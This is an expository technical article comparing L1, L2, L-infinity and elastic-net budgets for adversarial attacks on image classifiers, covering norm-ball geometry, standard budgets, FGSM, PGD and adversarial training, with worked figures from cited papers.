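# L2, L-infinity and elastic-net limits on adversarial attacks: what each lets an attacker change

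## Adversarial perturbations and the norms that measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The input is usually a photograph. A neural network labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly, though the two look the same to a person. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an evasion attack, which targets a model already in use rather than the data a model learns from.

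An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a network that labeled it "dog" would be correct. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change, which they measure with a norm, a function that turns a list of changes into one number. Several norms are in use, and a change that is small under one can be large under another, so the choice of norm determines what an attacker may do to the image.

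### Images, classifiers and gradients

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, or vector. A grey-scale image has one number, or value, per pixel, and a colour image has three, for the intensities of red, green and blue. Image files store values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step a file can record becomes 1/255, or about 0.004. Three collections of images recur throughout the research. MNIST contains grey-scale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each. ImageNet contains larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly used at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values each.

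A classifier takes such a vector x, computes a score called a logit for each class in a fixed set, and returns the class with the highest score as the label. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. Here θ stands for the network's parameters, which training adjusts. The loss is near zero when y gets a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

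Training relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. The training program repeatedly moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the last layer of the network to the first. Continuing the same calculation back to the image gives the gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss would rise with each value of the image. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss.

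### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) describes its tests under these three headings.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, which makes the attack harder by an amount that depends on the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a digit classifier in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and found that the hardest target class for each image required a change about three times as large, on average, as the easiest. Success rates are therefore not comparable between untargeted and targeted attacks, or between targeted attacks that choose their targets differently.

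A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores or, in some cases, just the labels. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target network builds the adversarial example on a different network and hopes that it also works on the target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured how well this works in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained small networks on each, and perturbed test digits until one network misclassified all of them. A network with a different layout, trained on the same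 half, misclassified 26.2% of those digits, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Larger perturbations transferred more often. When the researchers enlarged them by more than half, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size produced error rates under 3%.

### Four norms

What the attacker may change is the business of the norms. Write δ for the perturbation, the vector of changes, so that the altered image is x + δ. For a perturbation of n values the general formula is

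‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change accounts for more of the total, and the limit, the L-infinity norm, is the size of that change alone. The L0 "norm" counts the changed values. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is commonly called one. For a four-value image and the perturbation δ = (0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0), the four measures are as follows.

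| Norm | What it measures | For δ = (0.2, −0.4, 0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed values | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of absolute changes | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.6 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.4 |

Differences in pixel scale and L0 counting can make comparisons between papers misleading. The L1, L2 and L-infinity figures are 255 times larger when pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. For L0 in colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed, whereas an earlier L0 attack they compare with theirs counts each colour separately. Changing all three colours of one pixel therefore counts as 1 or 3, depending on the convention.

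Attacks on images must also keep every value of x + δ between 0 and 1, written x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ, because a norm limit alone can allow invalid pixel values. If the second value above started at 0.3, subtracting 0.4 would leave −0.1, which no screen can show. This requirement, called the pixel box, leaves dark values little room to decrease and bright values little room to increase, even when the norm limit allows a larger change.

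### The attacker's problem in two forms

A fixed-budget attack sets the size of the perturbation first and asks how much damage fits inside it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ε is the budget, and the perturbations that satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε make up the norm ball, whose shape differs from norm to norm. A minimum-norm attack sets the damage first and asks how small a perturbation will do it:

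minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where C(x + δ) is the label the classifier returns. For a targeted attack with target t, the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t, and the fixed-budget version lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. The elastic-net attack belongs to the minimum-norm family, with a weighted mix of L1 and squared L2 in place of a single norm.

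Solving either problem exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, as Dong and colleagues note, so attacks use approximations. These can overestimate a network's robustness but not underestimate it. A perturbation that changes the label proves that the network can fail at that distance, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might have succeeded.

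The formulas treat pixel values as continuous, but an image file allows only 256 levels for each value, and rounding to the nearest level can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner round their results and, where rounding spoils an attack, repair it by adjusting one value at a time. They report that rounding rarely matters for a one-step L-infinity attack with a limit of 0.1, but it does matter for attacks with perturbations as small as theirs.

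### From distances to a curve

The common yardstick for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack within a given budget. A minimum-norm attack yields this figure for every budget at once. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation the attack found for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network was wrong to begin with. Then

robust accuracy at ε = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) / (number of test images)

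Suppose that five images are at distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 from misclassification. With no perturbation, the network classifies four of the five correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy falls to 60% at a budget of 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on this curve of accuracy against budget, so the tester has to run it again at other budgets to trace the rest. The attack success rate measures how often the attacker succeeds, but it can have a different denominator. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that the network originally classified correctly. At a budget of 0.5, the success rate is therefore two out of four, or 50%, even though the network misclassifies 60% of all five images.

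An attack can only overstate the smallest distance, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one, and more searching can only lower it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) draw a practical rule from this in *Adversarial Frontiers*. If a new defence's curve after a low-compute attack is below an established defence's curve after a high-compute attack, the tester can discard the new defence immediately. If it is above, the tester can't tell which defence is better until the new one has faced the high-compute attack too.

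### How the norms entered the field

Attacks on classifiers predate the use of norms to measure them. Researchers were defeating spam filters by editing e-mails in 2004, and Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that this early work could change every character of a message. The requirement that the change be small came with the work on deep networks. Serban, Poll and Visser doubt that this requirement has much to do with security, since a machine cannot tell a small perturbation from a large one.

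In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem using the L2 norm and requiring pixel values to stay within their valid range. The changes needed were surprisingly small. For one small network, the average distortion needed to misclassify every MNIST training digit was 0.058, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels, gives an L2 norm of about 1.6. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was many times stronger and made digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. The network was vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which an optimiser can find easily but random noise almost never matches.

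The case for L-infinity came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to answer differently when every single change is smaller than that. This is a condition on the largest change, which is to say on the L-infinity norm. They then showed why even a simple linear model breaks it. Such a model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 0.03 for an MNIST digit and about 5.9 for an ImageNet photograph, although the L-infinity norm is the same in both. (The comparison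 holds m fixed; a model with more inputs may well have smaller weights.)

The precision argument is sound, but it covers only changes too small for the file to record. Most later work allows changes several times larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which they had to justify on different grounds, namely that the digits are essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read them easily after such a change. This justification relies on human perception, and researchers still dispute whether any norm captures it.

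### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best under attack. At each training step, an attack perturbs the current batch of images, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images under their correct labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) expressed this as choosing θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in a set S. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, with a one-step attack, had cut the error on adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a stronger, repeated attack, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget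 of 8/255; the best networks that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026 kept about 68% at that budget. Adversarial training requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The trainer also has to choose S before training starts, so the network is trained against one norm and perhaps not against the others.

### Budgets in common use

Most published comparisons fix one budget per norm and dataset. The values below, on the 0-to-1 scale, are the reference budgets that Scionis and colleagues list for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

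| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

The numbers in a row are on different scales, so the L1 attacker is not stronger just because 12 is larger than 0.5. The numbers can also change over time. Three of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested in 2019 had been built for an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the present one.

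The best defence can also change with the budget, because the curves of two defences may cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two. However, the range included budgets far from the standard ones. Under L-infinity, they found only one pair of defences whose curves crossed above the standard budget, which suggests that most of the rank changes in that norm happen at smaller budgets.

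## What each budget lets an attacker change

How an attacker can change an image depends on the shape of the norm ball that limits the perturbation. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can alter every value in a photograph, but none by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. With an L1 budget of 12, an attacker can use the whole budget turning four black pixels white.

### Square, circle and diamond

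The shapes are easiest to draw for an image with only two values. Each perturbation is a point (δ₁, δ₂) in the plane, with the unaltered image at the centre. An L-infinity budget of 1 gives a square with sides at −1 and 1, an L2 budget of 1 gives a circle of radius 1, and an L1 budget of 1 gives a diamond with its corners on the axes. The diamond lies inside the circle, and the circle lies inside the square. All three meet at four points on the axes, where only one value has changed. They are furthest apart on the diagonals, where both values change by the same amount. In the direction of (1, 1), the square extends to (1, 1), the circle to about (0.71, 0.71) and the diamond to (0.5, 0.5). With three values, the square becomes a cube, the circle becomes a ball and the diamond becomes an octahedron.

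With n values, the L-infinity cube has 2ⁿ corners, and at each of them every value has changed by the full budget. The L1 diamond has 2n corners, and at each of them one value has changed by the full budget while the rest stay the same. A linear loss is highest at a corner, so L-infinity attacks tend to change every value slightly and L1 attacks tend to change a few values a lot.

Doubling the change to one value uses twice as much of an L1 budget. L2 limits the sum of the squared changes, so the same doubling contributes four times as much to that sum. L-infinity limits each value separately, so an attacker can change every value by any amount up to the limit, but can't change any value by more than that.

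### The body of constant elastic-net distortion

The elastic-net attack combines two of these prices. For a chosen weight β, the elastic-net distortion that it minimises is

β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² = (β|δ₁| + δ₁²) + … + (β|δₙ| + δₙ²)

Each value contributes separately to the elastic-net penalty, so one value is enough to show how it behaves. The L1 term β|δᵢ| is larger than the squared term δᵢ² until the change reaches β, after which the squared term is larger. With β = 0.01, about two and a half steps in an 8-bit image, the L1 term is ten times the squared term for a change of 0.001 and a tenth of it for a change of 0.1.

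The perturbations with a distortion of at most some constant c form a body between the diamond and the ball. Take two values again, with β = 1 and c = 2. The body meets the axes at 1, as the other three shapes do, and extends to about (0.62, 0.62) on the diagonal, past the diamond and short of the circle. Its outline consists of four arcs that bulge outwards and meet at corners on the axes. Completing the square shows what the arcs are. Where all the changes are positive, the boundary is

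(δ₁ + β/2)² + … + (δₙ + β/2)² = c + nβ²/4

which is part of a sphere centred on the point where every value equals −β/2. The other parts of the boundary are mirror images of this one.

Unlike a norm ball, the elastic-net body changes shape as it grows. Along the diagonal, the largest change to each coordinate is 0.5 times the largest change along an axis for a diamond, and 0.71 times for a circle. With β still at 1, this ratio for the elastic-net body is 0.50 when c is 0.02 and 0.70 when c is 200. The body is therefore almost a diamond when the change it allows in a single value is small compared with β, and almost a ball when that change is large.

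Elastic-net distortion, the squared L2 norm plus β times the L1 norm, is higher when a change of the same L2 length is spread over more values. For example, three perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image can all have an L2 length of 0.5: one changes a single value by 0.5, another changes 254 values by 8/255 each, and the third changes all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. The squared term is 0.25 in every case, but with β = 0.01 the total distortion is 0.255 for the first, 0.33 for the second and 0.53 for the third. Among perturbations of equal L2 length that fool the network, the one with the lowest distortion has the smallest L1 norm, so it usually changes less of the image.

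### Converting one norm into another

Two chains of inequalities connect the norms. For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁

‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞

The first chain holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest change, and because squaring the L1 sum gives all those squares plus cross terms that cannot be negative. Both inequalities become equalities when the attacker changes a single value, which corresponds to a corner of the diamond. Dividing the second chain by n shows that it holds because the average absolute change cannot exceed the root-mean-square change, which cannot exceed the largest change. Both of these inequalities become equalities when the attacker changes every value by the same amount, with each going up or down, which corresponds to a corner of the cube.

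For any p smaller than q, the general form is

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ n^(1/p − 1/q) ‖δ‖_q

For p of 2 or more, the Lp norm is never larger than the L2 norm, as the first chain shows for L-infinity. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) state the reverse in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, where they extend a theorem about L2 perturbations to all these norms. The error doesn't affect their conclusion that an Lp budget corresponds to an L2 budget at most n^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. They add that their proofs still hold and only the radius changes, but the radius can change a great deal. Each patch of their synthetic images has 1,024 values, so the factor for L-infinity is 32.

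### The standard budgets, value by value

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4. At a corner of the L-infinity cube, where every value has moved by 8/255, the L2 length is 8/255 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74 and the L1 sum is 8/255 × 3,072 ≈ 96. Every image has at least one such corner within the valid pixel range, because a value too high to increase by 8/255 can decrease by that much.

An L2 budget of 0.5 gives the attacker more choice in how to distribute the change. The attacker can change one value by 0.5, half the range from black to full brightness, or k values by 0.5/√k each. For example, 254 values, about one in twelve, can change by 8/255 each, or all 3,072 can change by about 2.3/255 each.

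With an L1 budget of 12, an attacker can raise 12 values from zero to full brightness. Each pixel has three values, so this is enough to turn four of the image's 1,024 pixels from black to white. The attacker could instead change 382 values by 8/255 each, or change every value in the image by 0.0039, which is just under 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store.

For the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, √n is about 388. Moving every value by the full L-infinity budget of 4/255 therefore gives an L2 length of 6.1, twice the standard L2 budget of 3.0. That L2 budget allows nine values to cross the whole range, about a quarter of all values to move by 4/255, or every value to move by about 2/255. The L1 budget of 40 allows 40 values to cross the range. Spread evenly, it would move each value by about a fifteenth of 1/255, which is too little for an 8-bit file to store.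 In a saved image, the L1 attacker can therefore change at most 40 × 255 = 10,200 values, or 7% of them. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 3,060 values, which is nearly the whole image.

The table lists the largest change, measured in each norm, that each standard budget allows. These maximums assume that pixel values stay within their valid range and that the image has enough fully dark or fully bright values for the attacker to use.

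| Dataset and budget | Largest single change | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1,164 |
| ImageNet, L1 40 | 1 | 6.3 | 40 |

The largest L2 change that an L-infinity budget allows grows with the square root of the number of values, so for square images it grows in proportion to their width. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it is 0.88 for an MNIST digit, 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an ImageNet photograph. A fixed L2 budget therefore becomes stricter as images grow. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the standard L-infinity budget halves. The standard L2 budget rises sixfold while image width rises sevenfold, so the root-mean-square change per value falls only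 slightly, from 2.3/255 to 2.0/255.

### Why no standard ball contains another

One ball contains another only if its budget is large enough to cover the other ball's extremes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the condition under which neither does. For p smaller than q, it is

ε_q < εₚ < n^(1/p − 1/q) ε_q

On CIFAR-10, neither the L2 ball nor the L-infinity cube contains the other, because the L2 budget of 0.5 lies between 0.031 and 1.74. If it were below 0.031, an attacker could not change any single value by more than 8/255, so the ball would fit inside the cube. Above 1.74, the ball would enclose the cube's corners and therefore the whole cube. Neither region contains the other under the ImageNet budgets either, since 0.016 < 3.0 < 6.1, or when the standard L1 budgets are paired with either of the others.

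A network that resisted every perturbation in two of the balls would still have gaps in the third. Croce and Hein work out how short an L2 perturbation can be and still lie outside both the L1 ball and the L-infinity ball. The shortest one moves a single value to the L-infinity limit and divides the rest of the L1 budget equally among the others, which gives a length of

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (n − 1))

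At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets this is 0.22. Robustness to both L1 and L-infinity attacks would therefore guarantee robustness to L2 attacks only up to 0.22, less than half the standard budget of 0.5. (For a linear classifier the guarantee extends further, to the convex hull of the two balls.)

### What the pixel box cuts away

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) points out that the pixel box removes part of every ball, but far more of the L1 ball than of the others. Along a single axis, an L1 ball with a budget of 12 is 24 long, and the box leaves a length of 1. An L2 ball with a budget of 0.5 is 1 long, and the box leaves at least half of that. The L-infinity cube loses nothing along an axis unless the value started within 8/255 of black or full brightness. The contrast is mainly due to the size of the L1 budget. On ImageNet, the L2 budget of 3.0 is also larger than the range of a value,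 so the box cuts off the extremes of the L2 ball as well.

Croce and Hein illustrate the effect of keeping image values between 0 and 1 with an image of three values and an L1 budget of 1. Without that restriction, the L1 ball is an octahedron, and each of its six corners puts the whole budget into one value. If all three values are strictly between 0 and 1, every corner falls outside the allowed range, so the best perturbation for a linear loss can no longer put the whole budget into one value.

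The number of values an L1 attacker must change to use up the budget depends on the image. For a budget of 12, changing 12 values is enough if each can move across the whole range. On a uniformly mid-grey image, no value can move by more than 0.5, so the attacker must change at least 24, and the largest possible L2 length falls from 3.46 to 2.45. Attacks that handle the L1 ball and the box of valid values separately, instead of projecting exactly onto their intersection, miss some of the perturbations the budget allows.

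### Where attacks actually land

Two balls can overlap and still yield quite different attacks. In 2019 Croce and Hein measured this difference by attacking ordinarily trained networks under one norm at a time and counting how many of the resulting perturbations also fitted within the budget for another norm. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the ball whenever it leaves. The table shows their results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs.

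| | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets: L1, L2, L-infinity | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 |
| L2 perturbations inside the L-infinity ball | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| L-infinity perturbations inside the L2 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 perturbations inside the L2 ball | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 perturbations inside the L1 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 perturbations inside the L-infinity ball | 0% | 0% | 0% |
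| L-infinity perturbations inside the L1 ball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The norm inequalities account for much of this. An L-infinity attack that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces an L2 length of 0.43, more than four times the L2 budget of 0.1. An L2 perturbation that uses its whole budget fits inside the L-infinity ball only if it spreads over enough values. On MNIST nine values can be enough, because nine changes of 0.1 have an L2 length of 0.3, and all the perturbations met the L-infinity limit. On CIFAR-10 the minimum is 163 values, and most perturbations were too concentrated to meet the limit.

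The minimum is also 163 for the traffic signs, but only 0.3% of the L2 perturbations fitted there, compared with 16% on CIFAR-10. The budgets limit the changes an attack can make, but the network's gradients determine how widely the attack spreads them.

The zeros between L1 and L-infinity are surprising because, as Croce and Hein note, most of the L1 ball, by volume, lies inside the L-infinity ball. At a random point in the CIFAR-10 L1 ball, a total change of at most 2 is spread over 3,072 values, so the average change is less than 0.0007, well under the L-infinity limit of 0.0078. But attacks concentrate the budget on the values that raise the loss most, and every L1 perturbation in the count moved at least one value past the L-infinity limit.

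These counts come from budgets between a sixth and a quarter of the standard ones on CIFAR-10, so the percentages may not hold at the standard budgets. A fixed-budget attack is also not designed to use less than its full budget or to stay within the budget of another norm. The zeros therefore show that attacks under different norms produce different perturbations, but a perturbation that fools the network and satisfies both budgets could still exist, because the attacks did not search for one. Even if the perturbations never coincide, a network that resists one kind of attack may also resist the other, and only an experiment can settle whether it does.

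### Budgets that only look comparable

Budgets in different norms limit different things, but because they are all written as plain numbers, people sometimes compare them directly. Khan and Krawczyk (2025) did so in the appendix to a revised version of *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, which studies systems that spot defective industrial products after seeing a few normal examples. Their main attack has an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They add an L2 attack with a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, and describe the L2 attacker as "structurally weaker" at "comparable nominal budgets".

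The L-infinity budget allows a much larger total change than the L2 budget. Each image consists of 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so it is 448 pixels square and has 602,112 values across three color channels. Changing every value by the L-infinity limit of 8/255 gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √602,112 = 24.3, about 97 times the L2 budget. The L2 budget allows a change of 8/255 in only about 64 values.

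Their explanation for the difference is also backwards. They write that the L2 limit spreads the change across all pixels, while the L-infinity limit lets individual pixels saturate. But the L-infinity limit keeps every value within eight steps of the original, and the L2 limit would let one value move by 64.

As one would expect from such unequal budgets, the L2 attack did less damage than the L-infinity attack. Khan and Krawczyk measure how often their defended detector ranks a defective product above a normal one. On one standard collection of product photographs, it did so 97.7% of the time without an attack, 93.6% under the L2 attack and 76.2% under the L-infinity attack. They rightly decline to conclude that the detector is especially robust to L2 perturbations, and the experiment also cannot show that L2 attacks are inherently weaker. The standard L2 budget is 29% of the distance from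 the cube's center to a corner on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet. The same proportions here would give L2 budgets of roughly 7 to 12, instead of 0.25.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) correctly convert an L-infinity budget to a comparable L2 budget. They use both norms to test how easily small perturbations disrupt the predictions of models that predict brain activity from images. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they multiply an L-infinity budget of 3/255 by 388, which gives 4.6, and set the L2 budget at 5. The models' sensitivities to the two attacks were closely related, with a correlation of 0.97 across the modelled brain locations, although the ranking of the models changed slightly.

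No L2 budget allows exactly the same changes as an L-infinity budget, even after a careful conversion, because the L2 limit is a ball and the L-infinity limit is a cube. An L2 budget of 5 encloses the whole L-infinity cube of 3/255, so the L2 attacker can make every change the L-infinity attacker can. The L2 attacker can also take 25 values from black to full brightness, which the L-infinity budget forbids. A smaller L2 budget would cut off the cube's corners.

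## How L2 and L-infinity attacks find their perturbations

Most white-box attacks use the gradient to choose a perturbation. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and g·δ stands for g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. If this were exact, the attacker could write down the best perturbation for any norm without searching. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only close to the image, so most attacks take the best step for the linear approximation, compute a new gradient and repeat.

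### The best step for a linear loss

Under L-infinity, the attacker can choose each change independently. Moving value i by ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign raises the loss by ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ in total.

Under an L2 limit of ε, the perturbation that has the largest dot product with the gradient g points in the same direction as g. The attacker therefore chooses εg/‖g‖₂, which gives a dot product of ε‖g‖₂. Under L1, changing any input value by one unit uses the same amount of the budget, so the attacker changes only the value with the largest gradient in magnitude, which gives a dot product of ε‖g‖∞.

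For a four-value image with g = (4, 2, −1, 0.5), the results are as follows.

| Budget | Best perturbation | Gain in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75 |
| L2, 0.2 | (0.174, 0.087, −0.043, 0.022) | 0.2 × 4.61 = 0.92 |
| L1, 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |

The gains rise down the table because the budgets increase. With four values, the L2 ball of 0.2 just encloses the L-infinity cube of 0.1, and the L1 ball of 0.4 just encloses the L2 ball. If all three budgets were 0.1, the gains would be 0.75 under L-infinity, 0.46 under L2 and 0.4 under L1.

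In every case, the gain is ε times the gradient's norm, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. By Hölder's inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p, so no perturbation within the budget can increase a linear loss by more than this.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the best single step for any p of 2 or more:

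δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

With q = 2 this is the L2 step, and as q approaches 1 it becomes the sign step. In the example, the largest gradient entry is eight times the smallest, and the L2 step keeps that ratio in the perturbation. At p = 4 the largest change is only twice the smallest, and at p = 32 it is 7% larger than the smallest.

### Why many weak gradients add up

In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an L-infinity attack gains εmn. If all n gradient entries have the same size m, an L2 attack gains εm√n and an L1 attack gains εm. At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets and with m = 0.01, the gains are 0.96 for L-infinity, 0.28 for L2 and 0.12 for L1. A concentrated gradient reverses the order. If one entry is 1 and the rest are zero, the L-infinity attack gains 0.031 and the L2 attack gains up to 0.5.

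The number of inputs therefore matters only to the extent that the gradient spreads over them. Mehouachi and Jabari measure the spread with a participation ratio, a quantity that they adapt from quantum mechanics:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ equals 1 when only one gradient entry is nonzero and n when all n entries have the same size, so it works as an effective count of the values that matter. In the example above, it is 2.6 out of 4. The cosine of the angle between the L2 step and the L-infinity step is √(PR₁/n), so the angle in the example is 36 degrees.

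On a linear loss, the L-infinity step gains more than the L2 step when √PR₁ exceeds the L2 budget divided by the L-infinity budget. At the standard budgets, ignoring the pixel box, this requires an effective count above 254 of the 3,072 values on CIFAR-10, or above about 36,600 of the 150,528 on ImageNet.

Random signs produce an average gain of zero, with a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂. With an evenly spread CIFAR-10 gradient, the correct signs gain about 55 times that standard deviation. Training on random noise is therefore a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with a random ±0.25 added to every pixel, it misclassified 86.2% of the digits they perturbed with the gradient's signs, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.

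### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, takes the best L-infinity step once:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

Clipping x′ to the range from 0 to 1 then keeps its pixel values valid. The attack requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and perturbations with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks were also linear enough for the method to work, and they were often confident in their wrong answers. One network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%.

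A single step is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM produced a randomly chosen target class. They found one for 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and only 2% of ImageNet photographs. Repeated small sign steps succeeded on 99% to 100% of the images in all three collections. The gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss some distance away, and a larger ε moves the image further from where the gradient was accurate.

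### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. (An attacker who raises the loss is strictly speaking ascending, but the name has stuck.) The procedure is:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Take a step of size α in the best direction for the norm, which is α·sign(g) for L-infinity and αg/‖g‖₂ for L2.
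4. If the image has left the norm ball or the pixel box, project it back.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

The projection also depends on the norm. Under L-infinity, the attack clips each change to lie between −ε and ε. Under L2, it multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε. For example, clipping the perturbation (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1) to an L-infinity budget of 0.1 gives (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which removes the differences in size. Scaling the same perturbation to an L2 budget of 0.2 gives about (0.155, 0.103, −0.052, 0.052), which keeps the direction.

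Under L-infinity, the perturbation limit and the valid pixel range both apply to each value separately, so clipping each value to the tighter limit gives the nearest values that satisfy both. Under L2, an attack can scale the perturbation to fit the L2 limit and then clip the pixel values to their valid range. The result satisfies both limits, but clipping can make the perturbation smaller than the L2 limit allows.

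Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46% under 20 PGD steps of 2/255. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 56.1% under FGSM. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 PGD steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

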